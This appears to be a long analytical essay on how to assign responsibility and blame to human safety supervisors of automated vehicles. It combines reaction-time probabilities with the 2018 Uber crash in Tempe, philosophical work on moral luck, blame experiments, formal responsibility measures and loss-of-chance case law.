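Before the response time is known, the odds that the supervisor was using a phone are 20 to 80, or 0.25. The likelihood ratio is how common a response of that length is with a phone, divided by how common it is without one. For the two curves in the running example, it equals (t / 3.04)^2.45, where t is the response time in seconds. At 3.5 s the ratio is 1.41, so the odds rise to 0.25 × 1.41 = 0.35, or a probability of 26%.

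| Response time | Probability that the supervisor was holding a phone |
|---|---|
| 2 s | 8% |
| 3.1 s | 21% |
| 3.5 s | 26% |
| 4 s | 33% |
| 5 s | 46% |
| 6 s | 57% |
| 8 s | 73% |

A response that barely misses the window is almost no evidence that the supervisor was using a phone, because responses of about 3 s are equally common on both curves. The 35% figure is higher than the probability for such a response because it averages over all late responses, including the very slow ones. Phone use becomes more likely than not once the response takes longer than 5.4 s, but its probability doesn't reach 95% until about 18 s.

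These results depend on how many supervisors hold a phone. If only 5% do, missing the window raises the probability to 10%, and if half do, to 68%. The results also depend on how much a phone slows people down. With the lower estimate from the driving experiments, a 26% increase in median reaction time, the 35% result falls to 30%.

The starting figure of 20% describes other supervisors, so it is a poor basis for blaming this one. If half the staff at a company used phones, a careful supervisor there would start under heavy suspicion because of what colleagues do. The calculation is better suited to deciding whether to investigate a late response.

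Several late responses by the same person are stronger evidence than one. Three misses in a row make a typical attentive supervisor an unlikely explanation, but they hardly distinguish a supervisor distracted by a phone from one who is attentive but slow. Suppose again that half of the log-scale variance comes from lasting differences between people. A typical attentive supervisor would then miss the 3 s window three times in a row in about 2% of cases. The figure is 46% for a typical supervisor who holds a phone every time, and 26% for an attentive supervisor who is slower than about five in six others.

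### What cameras and logs add

A camera that follows the supervisor's eyes can separate supervisors who were holding a phone from attentive ones. Suppose it flags 90% of those holding a phone and wrongly flags 5% of attentive ones. A flag then multiplies the odds of a phone by 18, and the probability that a supervisor who missed the window was holding one rises from 35% to 91%. Without a flag, it falls to 5%. The calculation assumes that the camera's errors are unrelated to how fast the supervisor responds. That assumption might fail in low sun, which could both cause camera errors and dazzle the supervisor.

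Investigators had this kind of evidence after a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. An Uber test car was driving itself at night when it hit and killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across the road. The car had slowed from about 44 mph to 39 mph by the moment of impact. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data and a camera facing the supervisor.

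| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 s | The supervisor looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 s | The system detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 s | The car leaves a curve and the road ahead is straight |
| 1.2 s | The system recognises that a collision is imminent and holds back its response for one second |
| About 1 s | The supervisor looks up |
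| 0.2 s | An alarm sounds |
| 0.02 s | The supervisor starts to steer |

The supervisor began to steer about 5.6 s after the system first detected the pedestrian, and about 3.9 s after the end of the curve. With the curves of the running example and 20% of supervisors on the phone, the probability that she was on the phone would be 53% if her response is timed from the detection, or 31% if it is timed from the end of the curve. Timed from the moment she looked up, her response took only about a second, which is faster than almost any attentive response in the running example, so slow reflexes don't explain the delay.

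The camera gave much clearer evidence. While the car was moving on public roads, the supervisor spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the console. She looked there 23 times in about the last three minutes, and seven of those glances lasted at least 3 s. She had looked down for 26.5 s without a break on the same stretch of road during an earlier lap.

She told investigators that just before the crash she had been using the car's tablet, which was part of her job, but the tablet's log showed that she had not touched it for 19 minutes. Streaming records showed that her account had been playing a television show throughout the trip. Together these records are hard to explain innocently, although neither is conclusive alone, since a show can play unwatched and a person can look down at something other than a screen.

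### A duty to watch or a duty to answer alarms

The NTSB estimated that an attentive supervisor in Tempe would have had 2 to 4 s to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond. More precisely, it calculated that hard braking had to begin within 3.5 s of the system's first detection or within 1.9 s of the end of the curve. It counted from the end of the curve as well because drivers in a curve don't usually look beyond their own lane.

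These deadlines match the time left before impact minus the 2.1 s needed for a full stop. But a braking car covers only about half as much ground in those 2.1 s as it would at a constant speed. The distances in the NTSB's own data give deadlines of about 4.3 s and 2.6 s, if the brakes act at full force immediately. Simulations by Volvo, which built the car, fit these longer deadlines. They suggest that automatic braking 1.4 s before impact (2.5 s after the end of the curve) would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement.

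The choice of deadlines matters for judging the supervisor. The attentive supervisor of the running example would have had a 25% to 80% chance of responding in time under the NTSB's deadlines, and a 54% to 91% chance under the longer ones. The NTSB concluded that an attentive supervisor would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and the longer deadlines support this better than the NTSB's own. Uber also told its supervisors to keep a foot above the brake pedal, which should have made them faster than ordinary car owners.

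All these windows apply only if the supervisor had a duty to watch the road. If her only duty had been to answer alarms, her window would have started 0.2 s before impact, too late for anyone to stop the car.

Which of these duties a driver has depends on the car. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) explain in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* that the driver of a Level 2 car must supervise continuously. In a Level 3 car, the driver may do something else until the car signals for help. In *Highly automated driving*, a 2025 simulator study, participants were told that they could read a text on a side screen while the car drove itself. When an alarm sounded, they had 8 s to take over.

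The same late response has a different meaning under the second duty. If the running example's curves applied to alarms, about 0.2% of attentive drivers would miss an 8 s window, compared with 2.7% of those looking at a phone. If 20% of drivers were on the phone, there would be a 79% probability that a driver who missed the window was one of them. The late response would therefore be strong evidence of distraction, but the distraction would not be a fault, because the car allows it. That permission would not cover a driver who heard the alarm and finished reading the page before responding.

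The supervisor of the Tempe car had the duty of a Level 2 driver, whatever the car's official level. Uber required its supervisors to monitor the road and the system, and banned phones. It also relied on them to notice emergencies themselves, since the system gave no alarm when it began to hold back its response. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a law journal article, classifies the car as Level 3 and asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation. Nobody could, but the Level 3 label is misleading about the supervisor's duty.

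In 2020, prosecutors charged the supervisor, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. According to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023), she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The NTSB, which does not assign blame, named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's weak safety management as a contributing factor.

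### Two careful supervisors and one collision

Suppose two equally attentive supervisors face the same stopped vehicle in identical cars, and a camera has ruled out distraction. One brakes after 2 s and prevents a collision, while the other brakes after 4 s and hits the vehicle. Neither chose their response time, so it is unclear why the slower one should deserve more blame.

The philosophers Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams made this problem famous in the 1970s as "moral luck". It arises from what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) calls the Control Principle, that people can be morally judged for something only to the extent that it depends on factors under their control. People find the principle convincing but break it all the time. In the encyclopedia's example, two conscientious drivers have forgotten to have their brakes checked. The brakes fail in both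 cars, but only one driver finds a child in the way. Most people would blame that driver more, although the child was there by chance.

One response is to keep the principle and accept equal blame. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman distinguishes what a person is responsible for from how blameworthy the person is. A would-be murderer who misses is not responsible for a death, but can be as blameworthy as one who succeeds. On this view, only the slower supervisor is responsible for a collision, but neither supervisor deserves blame, because both were watching the road.

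The same reasoning applies to supervisors who are using phones. About 30% of them brake in time, and they deserve as much blame for using the phone as the 70% who do not. So does everyone who uses a phone on a trip when the software works perfectly. This view is hard to reconcile with legal practice, which usually treats people more harshly when their carelessness does damage. As a view about blame, though, it is more convincing than the alternative, which makes the seriousness of a fault depend on what happens after it is complete.

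Bayes' rule helps to explain why people nevertheless blame unlucky supervisors more. An observer who doesn't know whether two supervisors were attentive has some reason to be more suspicious of the one who took 4 s to respond than the one who took 2 s, because the probability that the supervisor was on a phone is 33% for the first and 8% for the second. But this justifies only suspicion, and the difference disappears once the camera shows that both were watching.

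Luck also affects choices, which Nagel saw as a deeper difficulty. Whether a supervisor picks up a phone depends partly on temperament, how dull the trip is and whether a message happens to arrive. Nagel argues that if a judge removes everything that depends on luck, the area left for moral judgement shrinks "to an extensionless point". Anyone who excuses the slow response but not the phone use therefore has to explain why they treat the two differently. A practical answer is that a rule, a warning or a moment's thought can change whether someone picks up a phone, but cannot determine whether the next response takes 2 s or 4 s.

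### Answering for an outcome without being to blame

Tony Honoré's particular sense of "can" excused everyone who tried and failed, but in *Being Responsible and Being a Victim of Circumstance* (1998) he argues that a person can still be responsible for an outcome without being to blame for it. Someone who unavoidably trips a stranger should still apologise and help the stranger up. People who take on a role, such as running a business or leading a party, receive credit when things go well and discredit when they go badly, even if luck decided the outcome.

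On this view, the faster supervisor gets credit for preventing a collision and the slower one gets discredit for failing to, even though both did the job equally well. The slower supervisor might owe the people in the other vehicle an apology and an honest account of what happened. Honoré would not conclude from this that the supervisor deserves punishment. He writes that responsibility in this broad sense has no degrees, but that people vary in their capacity to control their behaviour, and so in how much they are to blame. A number between 0 and 1 would therefore measure blame, not responsibility in Honoré's sense.

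In *Outcome Responsibility*, Zellentin (2018) takes three reasons for this view from Honoré and the political philosopher David Miller. First, people who want credit for their talents, which are also a matter of luck, should accept discredit for their failures to be consistent. Second, the practice benefits everyone overall. Third, it fits people's understanding of themselves as agents who shape events rather than things that events happen to.

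The argument from consistency is the most persuasive in the case of the two supervisors. If the one who braked after 2 s accepts congratulations, it would be odd for the one who braked after 4 s to dismiss criticism. But the argument shows only that credit and discredit belong together, and someone could consistently give up both. An employer who pays bonuses for preventing collisions would treat the two supervisors differently from an employer who pays them for watching the road, and the second scheme seems fairer.

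Honoré's lecture is also mainly about things people do, such as running someone over, whereas the supervisor failed to stop something the software did. According to a *Book Review* of Honoré's essays, his theory covers omissions as well as actions. Even so, the supervisor's responsibility must come from the role, since a passenger who also failed to prevent the collision would be much less responsible.

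Zellentin adds a limit using Joseph Raz's idea of a sphere of secure competence, which is roughly the range of things a person can normally count on being able to do. A failure inside that range is still the person's own doing, even when it has no explanation. The attentive supervisor responds within 6 s on 99% of occasions, so a response of 7 s would be such a failure. Nobody could count on responding within 3 s, which has a 68% chance. On this reading, the supervisor who took 4 s has little to answer for, even in the weaker sense, and whoever relied on a response within 3 s has rather more to answer for.

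### Tracing the fault to an earlier choice

A supervisor holding a phone who sees the stopped vehicle and brakes as fast as possible is at fault for having picked up the phone, not for anything done at that moment. Zellentin discusses a similar example from Miller, in which an exceptionally clumsy person in a shop full of cut glass cannot help breaking things but could have stayed out of the shop.

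Zellentin lists three usual conditions for moral responsibility: the person could and should have known about the risk, could have acted otherwise, and caused the harm. The supervisor with the phone may fail the second condition if judged during the 3 s window, but easily meets the first two if judged at the moment of picking it up. The third remains uncertain because attentive supervisors are sometimes too late as well. The lost chance is a way to measure that uncertainty.

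In Tempe, the camera recorded the supervisor's earlier choice. About 15 minutes before the drive began, while the car was still in the garage, she took a phone out of her backpack and placed it at the bottom of the console. She knew the company's rule, had three weeks of training and had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. A judge does not have to decide whether she could have braked in the final second, because the earlier choice is the one that mattered.

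But tracing can go too far. Someone could trace the crash to the supervisor's decision to take the job, or to Uber's decision five months earlier to put one supervisor in each car instead of two. An earlier choice is a fault only if it was already a bad one given what the person knew then. By that test, she was at fault for bringing out the phone but not for taking the job.

Mind-wandering is harder to trace. A supervisor who watches the road while thinking about dinner may respond as slowly as one using a phone, but never decided to stop paying attention and may not have noticed the lapse. A gaze camera would probably classify this supervisor as attentive. An earlier choice may be to blame, such as starting the trip without enough sleep or ignoring a rule about breaks. Often there is no such choice, because a rested supervisor who follows every rule can still lose focus.

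Greenberg describes H. L. A. Hart's capacity test for negligence, which suggests how to judge such cases. Most people can return their attention to the road when they notice it has wandered, so a driver who lets it wander for a moment on a busy street had that capacity and failed to use it. It is much less clear that anyone can watch a reliable machine for hours without their attention wandering. The NTSB, summarising decades of research, says that people are very poor at this task and detect failures less often when the system rarely fails.

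This also affects the attentive baseline. If even conscientious supervisors drift for a third of the time, and drifting slows them as much as a phone does, their chance of braking in time is about 55%, instead of the 68% of a supervisor who never drifts. Judging someone against the 68% would then blame them for falling short of a standard no human supervisor meets. The more of this drifting a judge includes in the baseline, the less blame the individual bears, and the more reason there is to ask who thought a person could do the job.

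Boredom may partly explain a supervisor's phone use. The NTSB calls the Tempe supervisor's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the decline in monitoring that follows when a system seldom fails, but it also describes her 26.5 s glance as deliberate. Both descriptions can be true. A dull job reduces a supervisor's blame somewhat because it makes the phone more tempting, but the supervisor can still leave it in a bag.

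### How people assign blame

Most people don't distinguish between a phone and a wandering mind as sharply as this, at least in experiments. In one online experiment, researchers gave each of 250 people with driving licences one of five stories about a driver called Robyn. In every story, a partly automated car drives well for a long time, then suddenly asks Robyn to take over, and Robyn fails to prevent a crash. Robyn is attentive in one story and distracted in the other four, for seconds or minutes, by either the car's entertainment system or a wandering mind.

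Participants rated on scales from 0 to 100 how aware Robyn was, how able Robyn was to take control, and how responsible Robyn, the car and its manufacturer were for the accident. They rated Robyn's awareness about 31 points lower when Robyn was distracted, and those who rated awareness lower also tended to rate ability lower.

But these judgements had almost no connection with how responsible participants held Robyn. An extra point of ability went with 0.07 points more responsibility, and an extra point of awareness with 0.01 points less, and neither figure differed significantly from zero. Participants assigned a distracted Robyn about 10 points more responsibility than an attentive one, whether the distraction came from the entertainment system or a wandering mind. They assigned the manufacturer about 56 points less than Robyn and the car about 65 points less, and assigned neither more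 when Robyn was less able to intervene.

The researchers consider this unreasonable. Flemisch and colleagues argue for a balance between ability and responsibility, and the researchers follow them in concluding that a driver's responsibility should not exceed the driver's ability to control the car. They argue that if using the automation reduces that ability, responsibility should move to the manufacturer.

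Many participants disagreed, writing in their comments that Robyn had chosen to use the car, should have known from the manual what it required, and had accepted the duty to supervise it. The researchers reply that the duty itself is unreasonable, since even highly trained pilots struggle to monitor an autopilot for long. The few participants who mentioned such human limits held Robyn less responsible.

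Tracing shows where each side is right. If ability at the moment of the takeover sets the ceiling, picking up a phone lowers it from 68% to 30%. The phone then becomes an excuse again, unless the judge measures ability just before the supervisor picked it up. The participants were therefore right not to excuse Robyn for using the entertainment system. The researchers' ceiling is more convincing than the participants' reply when the supervisor's mind wanders, because there is no such earlier moment to judge, and accepting a duty makes someone blameworthy for failing at it only if they could have known how hard it would be.

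The experiment is weaker evidence about mind-wandering than it first appears. Each participant read only one story, so nobody compared a driver who chose to look away with one whose mind wandered. The estimated difference in responsibility between the two causes was about 4 points, but the data are compatible with a difference of 10. The researchers also deliberately left the meaning of "responsibility" open. A participant who took it to mean Robyn's duty as a driver could sensibly ignore whether Robyn was able to prevent the crash, because the duty to watch exists either way.

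### Having a choice and having enough time

In an earlier set of experiments, ability also explained little of the blame. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, described cars in which a human and a machine share control and both fail to avoid a pedestrian. Participants blamed the human more than the machine, by about 17 points out of 100 in one study and 13 in another, although they rated the two as equally competent. When only one made a mistake, they blamed humans and machines about equally. They also blamed a machine that started the error less when its backup was a human (57 points) than when its backup was another machine (68 points).

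Control does seem to matter when the differences in it are more obvious. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026), a survey of fire service staff, cites research in which people held humans less responsible as the level of automation rose, partly because the humans seemed to have less control. People still held humans partly responsible at high levels of automation. They may pay much more attention to whether the driver had a steering wheel and a brake pedal than to whether there was time to use them.

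Supervisors themselves may think in a similar way. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. After an alarm, they had up to seven seconds to choose an action. An AI system left them all six possible actions or only four, two or one, and they could also reject every action offered. Those with one action felt less responsible than the others, but among those with two or more, the number of actions made no clear difference.

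Drivers' sense of control can also depend on the design of the car. George and colleagues tested 24 drivers in a simulator. In every automated trial, the car silently steered towards a motorcyclist, and only the driver could prevent a crash. The drivers said they felt less in control when the steering wheel resisted them or the car seemed to have other intentions. The researchers treat these results as preliminary because there were so few participants, all from one university.

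How responsible people feel is a poor guide to whether they could have prevented the harm. In the drone experiment, Faas and colleagues arranged the last emergency so that every action led to a crash, even though some looked plausible, and asked participants about responsibility straight afterwards. Those who had been given a choice still felt more responsible than those who had not.

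## Turning the chance of prevention into a degree of responsibility

Neither observers nor supervisors seem to give much weight to the chance of prevention, so anyone who wants it to count needs an explicit formula. To compare the formulas, suppose that the supervisor in the running example braked too late, a camera recorded a phone in the supervisor's hand, and nobody else is at fault. The formulas give quite different results, mostly because they measure different things.

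### How much the phone raised the risk

The simplest formula subtracts an attentive supervisor's probability of braking too late from the actual supervisor's. The supervisor with the phone had a 70% chance of being too late and an attentive one would have had a 32% chance, so the phone raised the probability of the collision by 0.70 − 0.32 = 0.38. This added risk equals the lost chance of prevention. An attentive supervisor who brakes too late scores 0, because watching the road added no risk.

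Vallentyne (2008), in *Brute Luck and Responsibility*, argues for measuring responsibility for an outcome by how much an action changes the outcome's probability. If rain is certain to fall in a minute and someone opens an umbrella, nobody would hold that person responsible for the rain, because it was coming anyway. The size of the change also seems to matter. Someone who punctures a tyre in excellent condition is more responsible for the flat than someone who punctures a tyre in very poor condition, even though both made a flat certain.

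Vallentyne compares a choice with the probability of the outcome just before it, rather than with what a role requires. That probability depends on how likely the person was to choose each option. If the supervisor had a 20% chance of picking up the phone, the probability of being late was already 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 32%, or about 40%, so picking it up added 30 points. For a habitual user with a 90% chance of picking it up, doing so added only about 4 points.

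On this baseline, the worse the habit, the less responsible the supervisor is for each use of the phone. Vallentyne accepts this, because people don't choose the dispositions they start with, and replies that small contributions can add up. In one example, a player has a 90% chance of pressing a certain button each second and wins $1,000 for pressing it 32 times in a row. Each press changes the odds only slightly, but the 32 presses together raise the chance of winning from about 3% to 100%.

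That reply works for habits people built themselves, but an employer can't reconstruct a lifetime of choices. The attentive baseline is fairer here, because both supervisors accepted a role that required watching the road and added the same danger by not doing so. Someone who struggles to resist a phone through no fault of their own may deserve leniency, but that should be treated as a separate excuse.

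### Discounting for the cost of acting better

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, also start from the difference in probability, but reduce it when acting better would have cost more. In their example, Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Doing nothing raised the probability of Tom's death from 0 to 1, yet few people would blame Bob. Their formula is

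degree of blameworthiness = d × (N − c) / N

Here d is the increase in the probability of harm compared with some alternative action, and c is the extra cost of that alternative, or zero if it costs no more. N is larger than any of the costs, and a larger N gives cost less weight. The judge calculates the result for every alternative and keeps the highest.

Suppose leaving a message unread would have cost the supervisor $5 and N is $100. The degree of blameworthiness is 0.38 × 0.95, or 0.36. If the message came from a hospital about the supervisor's child, and missing it would have cost the equivalent of $60, the degree falls to 0.15. If N is $1,000, the hospital message lowers the degree only to 0.36. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that the size of the discount is "somewhat subjective".

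Their formula also compares the supervisor with the best available alternative, even if the role didn't require it. Suppose that keeping a foot above the brake pedal for the whole trip would have cut the attentive median from 2.5 s to 2.3 s and raised the chance of braking in time to 75%. An attentive supervisor who rested that foot on the floor and braked too late gets a score of 0.07, minus a discount because holding the foot up is tiring. The score for the supervisor with the phone rises to 0.45 before any discount. A judge who thinks ordinary attention is enough has to exclude such alternatives from the comparison.

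Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let the judge decide whose probabilities to use, and they think a person's own estimate is often the wrong one. A driver who has had several beers may believe an accident is unlikely, and a doctor who failed to read the warnings may prescribe a dangerous drug. The judge should likewise assess a supervisor using the probabilities the supervisor ought to have had.

Even then, the 0.38 applies only once the software has failed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use probabilities from before the action, and when the supervisor picked up the phone, a failure was unlikely. If the software fails like this on one trip in a thousand, using the phone raised the probability of such a collision from 0.00032 to 0.00070, a difference of 0.00038. That difference is useful for comparing phone use with other risks, such as speeding. The 0.38 is a better measure of how much using the phone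 weakened the supervisor's response to a failure that did happen.

### What would have happened without the phone

After the collision, people usually want to know whether it would have happened if the supervisor had been watching the road. The answer depends on what else changes in the imagined case.

Suppose the phone is removed and everything else that affected the response, such as glare or tiredness, stays the same. In the running example, the phone can be treated as making every response 48% longer. A supervisor who took 4 s with the phone would then have taken 2.7 s without it and prevented the collision. One who took 5 s would have taken 3.4 s and still been too late. The table shows the results for 100 supervisors with phones.

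| Response with the phone | Number of supervisors | Result without the phone |
|---|---|---|
| Within 3 s | 30 | In time |
| Between 3 and 4.4 s | 38 | In time |
| After more than 4.4 s | 32 | Too late |

Without the phone, 38 of the 70 collisions would not have happened. If the judge knows only that the response was late, the probability that attention would have prevented the collision is therefore 38/70, or 54%.

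A judge might instead imagine the supervisor facing the event again while watching the road, with a new response time drawn at random from the attentive distribution. The chance of prevention is then 68%. Both calculations use the same two curves, and a judge can easily switch from one calculation to the other without noticing. The results differ because a late response suggests that the circumstances were unfavourable, and a fresh draw ignores this information.

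The choice between keeping the original reaction-time draw and taking a fresh one matters even more for an attentive supervisor who reacted too late. With the original draw, imagining that this supervisor had been attentive changes nothing, so the probability of prevention is 0%. With a fresh draw it is 68%, the same as for the supervisor with the phone. A fresh draw therefore can't measure what the phone contributed. It is closer to Austin's point that a golfer could have holed the putt he missed, which concerns ability rather than conduct.

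Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, study computer models in which several agents act under uncertainty. Knowing the probability of each next event isn't enough to work out what would have happened if one agent had acted differently. They therefore write every random event as a fixed rule with a hidden random input, then change the action and keep the hidden inputs the same. But several models of this kind can match the same probabilities and still give different answers about what would have happened, so the choice of model can determine which actions count as causes.

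No experiment can remove this uncertainty for the supervisor, because nobody responds to the same event both with and without a phone. The 70% and 32% alone allow any answer from 54% to 97%. An answer near 97% would mean that nearly everyone who was late with the phone would have been in time without it. For that to be true, the phone would also have to prevent almost as many collisions as these two rates allow.

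The result is exactly 54% if we assume, plausibly, that the phone never prevents a collision that the supervisor would otherwise have been too late to prevent. A fresh draw instead implies that in about 10 of every 100 cases, the supervisor brakes in time with the phone but would have been too late without it. The phone might occasionally help by keeping a bored supervisor awake, but surely not that often.

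A judge could also keep the person's lasting traits and redraw only what varies between occasions. If half of the log-scale variance comes from lasting differences between people, the resulting chance is 59% for the supervisor with the phone and 46% for the attentive one. This is a reasonable estimate of the same person's chance of succeeding on another occasion, but a judge who uses it to assign responsibility still credits the attentive supervisor's conduct with a difference it didn't make.

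If the exact response time is known, keeping the same draw seems to give a definite answer, but that answer relies too heavily on the assumption that a phone lengthens every response by the same proportion. It implies that the phone was decisive for a supervisor who took 4 s and irrelevant for one who took 5 s, which would excuse the slower of the two. The phone may have delayed the slower supervisor by more than the assumed proportion, for example because the message was unusually absorbing.

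### Why the two measures move apart

The increase in risk and the probability that attention would have prevented the collision can move in opposite directions. The table gives both for several time windows, with the same draw.

| Time window | Increase in risk from the phone | Probability that attention would have prevented the collision |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 0.23 | 24% |
| 3 s | 0.38 | 54% |
| 4 s | 0.30 | 72% |
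| 6 s | 0.10 | 87% |

With a 6 s window, most supervisors with phones still brake in time, so using a phone raises the risk of a collision by only 10 percentage points. But when one of them brakes too late, the phone is very probably the reason. A judge who based responsibility on that increase in risk after a crash would hold the supervisor less responsible with a 6 s window than with a 3 s one, even though the collision was easier to avoid.

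The probability of prevention also stays the same however rarely the software fails. If it fails on one trip in a thousand, the probability is 0.00038/0.00070, which is again 54%.

Each measure suits a different way of charging for the damage. Suppose 100 supervisors with phones face the stopped vehicle and each collision does $20,000 of damage. The phones cause 38 extra collisions and so $760,000 of damage. If all 100 pay, including the 30 who braked in time, each should pay 38% of $20,000, or $7,600. If only the 70 who crashed pay, each has to pay 54%, or about $10,900, because charging them 38% would recover only $532,000 of the $760,000.

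The 0.38 therefore suits a judgement of conduct, which should be the same for lucky and unlucky phone users, while the 54% suits compensation after a crash. Vallentyne reaches a similar result by dividing the luck in the outcome between the choice and the situation before it, in proportion to how much each contributed to its chance. If the supervisor was very unlikely to pick up the phone, the choice contributed 0.38 of the 0.70, so responsibility after the harm is 54%. If the supervisor had a 20% chance of picking it up, responsibility is 43%.

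### Separating responsibility from blame

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on that person's action. When a candidate wins an election 6–5, each supporter's vote is decisive, so k is 0 and each has a responsibility of 1. When the candidate wins 11–0, five other supporters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each has a responsibility of 1/6.

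A supervisor who took 4 s because of the phone has a responsibility of 1. For one who took 5 s and would have been late anyway, the responsibility is 0 if the judge treats the glare or tiredness behind the slow response as fixed background. If the judge treats it as a fact that could have been different, changing that one fact is enough to make the phone decisive, so the responsibility is 1/2. Chockler and Halpern give 1/2 to each of two people whose rocks shatter a bottle at the same moment.

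Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the average degree of responsibility over the situations the person considered possible before acting. In their example, a firing squad has ten marksmen, only one of them has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but all ten marksmen have a degree of blame of 1/10.

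The supervisor with the phone similarly does not know whether the phone will matter this time. If the circumstances are treated as fixed background, then given that the software fails, the supervisor's responsibility is 1 with a probability of 38% and 0 otherwise, so the degree of blame is 0.38. Treating the circumstances as changeable adds half of 32%, or 0.16, for a total of 0.54. This matches the 54% from the previous calculation only by coincidence.

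The degree of blame also depends on which beliefs the judge uses. It is 0 given the actual beliefs of a supervisor convinced that the software never fails, and 0.38 given the beliefs the supervisor should have had about a failure. It rises to 0.54 given what people know after the collision, because the judge can then rule out the 30% of cases in which the supervisor would have braked in time. Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories have used each of these three sets of beliefs. The increase in risk and the probability of prevention are thus the same calculation, made before and after the collision.

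Some evidence suggests that people reason this way about groups. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which players of a game counted triangles. Chockler and Halpern's formula predicted participants' judgments of responsibility better than either a test of whether each player's answer was decisive or a measure of how far off each answer was. This only weakly supports using the formula for a lone supervisor, because its main advantage is that it counts what other people would have had to do differently.

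### What a good measure should satisfy

In *Quantifying Responsibility with Probabilistic Causation*, Hiller and Heitzig (2021) prefer changes in probability to all-or-nothing tests of causation. One such test counts an event as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. By that test, a person's birth is a cause of what they do in their fifties. The test also fails when two people each do enough to cause the harm alone, because the harm would still have happened if only one of them had acted.

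In one of their test cases, someone can rescue a stranger immediately or hesitate and risk being too late. An attentive supervisor could face the same choice if she notices that the car isn't slowing and can either brake at once or wait half a second to see whether the software recovers. Waiting lowers the chance of braking in time from 68% to 50%, so the decision to wait adds 0.18 to the risk. An involuntary delay of the same length involves no such decision, so its degree of responsibility is 0.

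Hiller and colleagues state what a measure should do as formal conditions, or axioms. Three of them apply to single decisions:

- An action gets the same score in situations that the person cannot tell apart.
- An action gets 0 if it certainly avoids the harm and every alternative certainly leads to it.
- An action gets 1 if it certainly leads to the harm and every alternative certainly avoids it.

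No measure can satisfy all three conditions. Suppose two driverless cars approach each other and will crash unless both move to their own right or both to their own left. If the second car's software can't detect which way the first has gone, moving right avoids a crash in one situation and causes one in the other. Moving right should therefore get 0 in the first situation and 1 in the second, but it should also get the same score in both because the software can't tell them apart.

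A related conflict arises when the cars do crash. Either both carry responsibility that neither had a sure way to avoid, or nobody is responsible. Hiller and colleagues prove that no measure that treats indistinguishable situations alike can rule out both results.

Three measures assign a degree of responsibility to a decision. The simplest is how much the decision raises the guaranteed probability of harm, which is the probability that remains even with the best future choices and the most favourable circumstances. The second is the largest amount by which the action falls short of the best option in any scenario. The third subtracts from this shortfall the risk that even the most cautious action involves.

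For a lone supervisor whose software has failed, all three measures give 0.38, and since watching the road is always the better option, the conflicts don't arise. The measures diverge if the judge includes the possibility that the software works, without knowing how likely that is. The increase in guaranteed probability is then 0, because looking at the phone doesn't guarantee any risk of a collision, while the other two remain at 0.38. The increase in guaranteed probability is therefore unsuitable for judging supervisors, since it assigns no responsibility to anyone who might have been lucky.

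The condition about situations that a person can't tell apart also supports separating conduct from outcome. When picking up the phone, the supervisor can't know whether the response will take 4 s or 5 s. A score of 0.38 in both cases avoids treating the same decision differently, as a score of 1 in one case and 0 in the other would.

Hiller and colleagues also consider how to combine the scores for several bad decisions. Four of their conditions together allow only one rule, which subtracts each score from 1, multiplies the results, and subtracts the product from 1. Suppose starting the trip short of sleep raises the chance of being late from 32% to 42%, and picking up the phone raises it further to 80%. The scores are 0.10 and 0.38, and the rule gives 1 − 0.90 × 0.62, or 0.44. But the two decisions together raised the risk by 0.48, so the rule understates their effect. The rule works better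 for separate gambles. For example, an operator who twice ignores a machine's warning, each time with a 90% risk of disaster, gets 0.99.

### What courts do with the same numbers

In ordinary negligence cases, many courts award full damages if the negligence more likely than not caused the harm, and nothing otherwise. With the same draw, the 54% probability just passes this test, so the supervisor would owe the full $20,000. But with the lower estimate of how much phones slow people down, the probability falls to about 41% and the supervisor would owe nothing. With a fresh draw, the probability is 68% under either estimate, so an unnoticed choice between the two calculations could decide the claim.

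American courts have looked for alternatives in medical cases. In 1974, the health provider Group Health failed to diagnose Leslie Herskovits's lung cancer, and the delay of about six months reduced his chance of surviving for five years from 39% to 25%. Group Health argued that his family had to show that he would have had at least a 51% chance of survival with a prompt diagnosis. In the Washington Supreme Court's lead opinion in *Herskovits v. Group Health Cooperative of Puget Sound*, Dore (1983) rejected this requirement because it would be "a blanket release from liability" whenever a patient's chance of survival was below 50%.

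Dore held that the lost 14 percentage points were enough evidence for a jury to consider whether the delay caused the death. The family could recover only damages caused directly by the death being premature, such as lost earnings, and not damages for all the harm the death caused. The opinion did not multiply those damages by 14%. The Washington Supreme Court later noted that a majority had accepted this kind of claim but no single opinion had received five votes.

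Group Health's 51% test used the patient's original chance of survival, the fresh-draw figure. If the delay never helped anyone, only 14 of every 75 patients who died within five years, or 19%, would have survived that long without it. The test can also be too generous to patients. Someone whose chance fell from 60% to 50% would pass it, although only 10 of every 50 deaths would have been due to the negligence.

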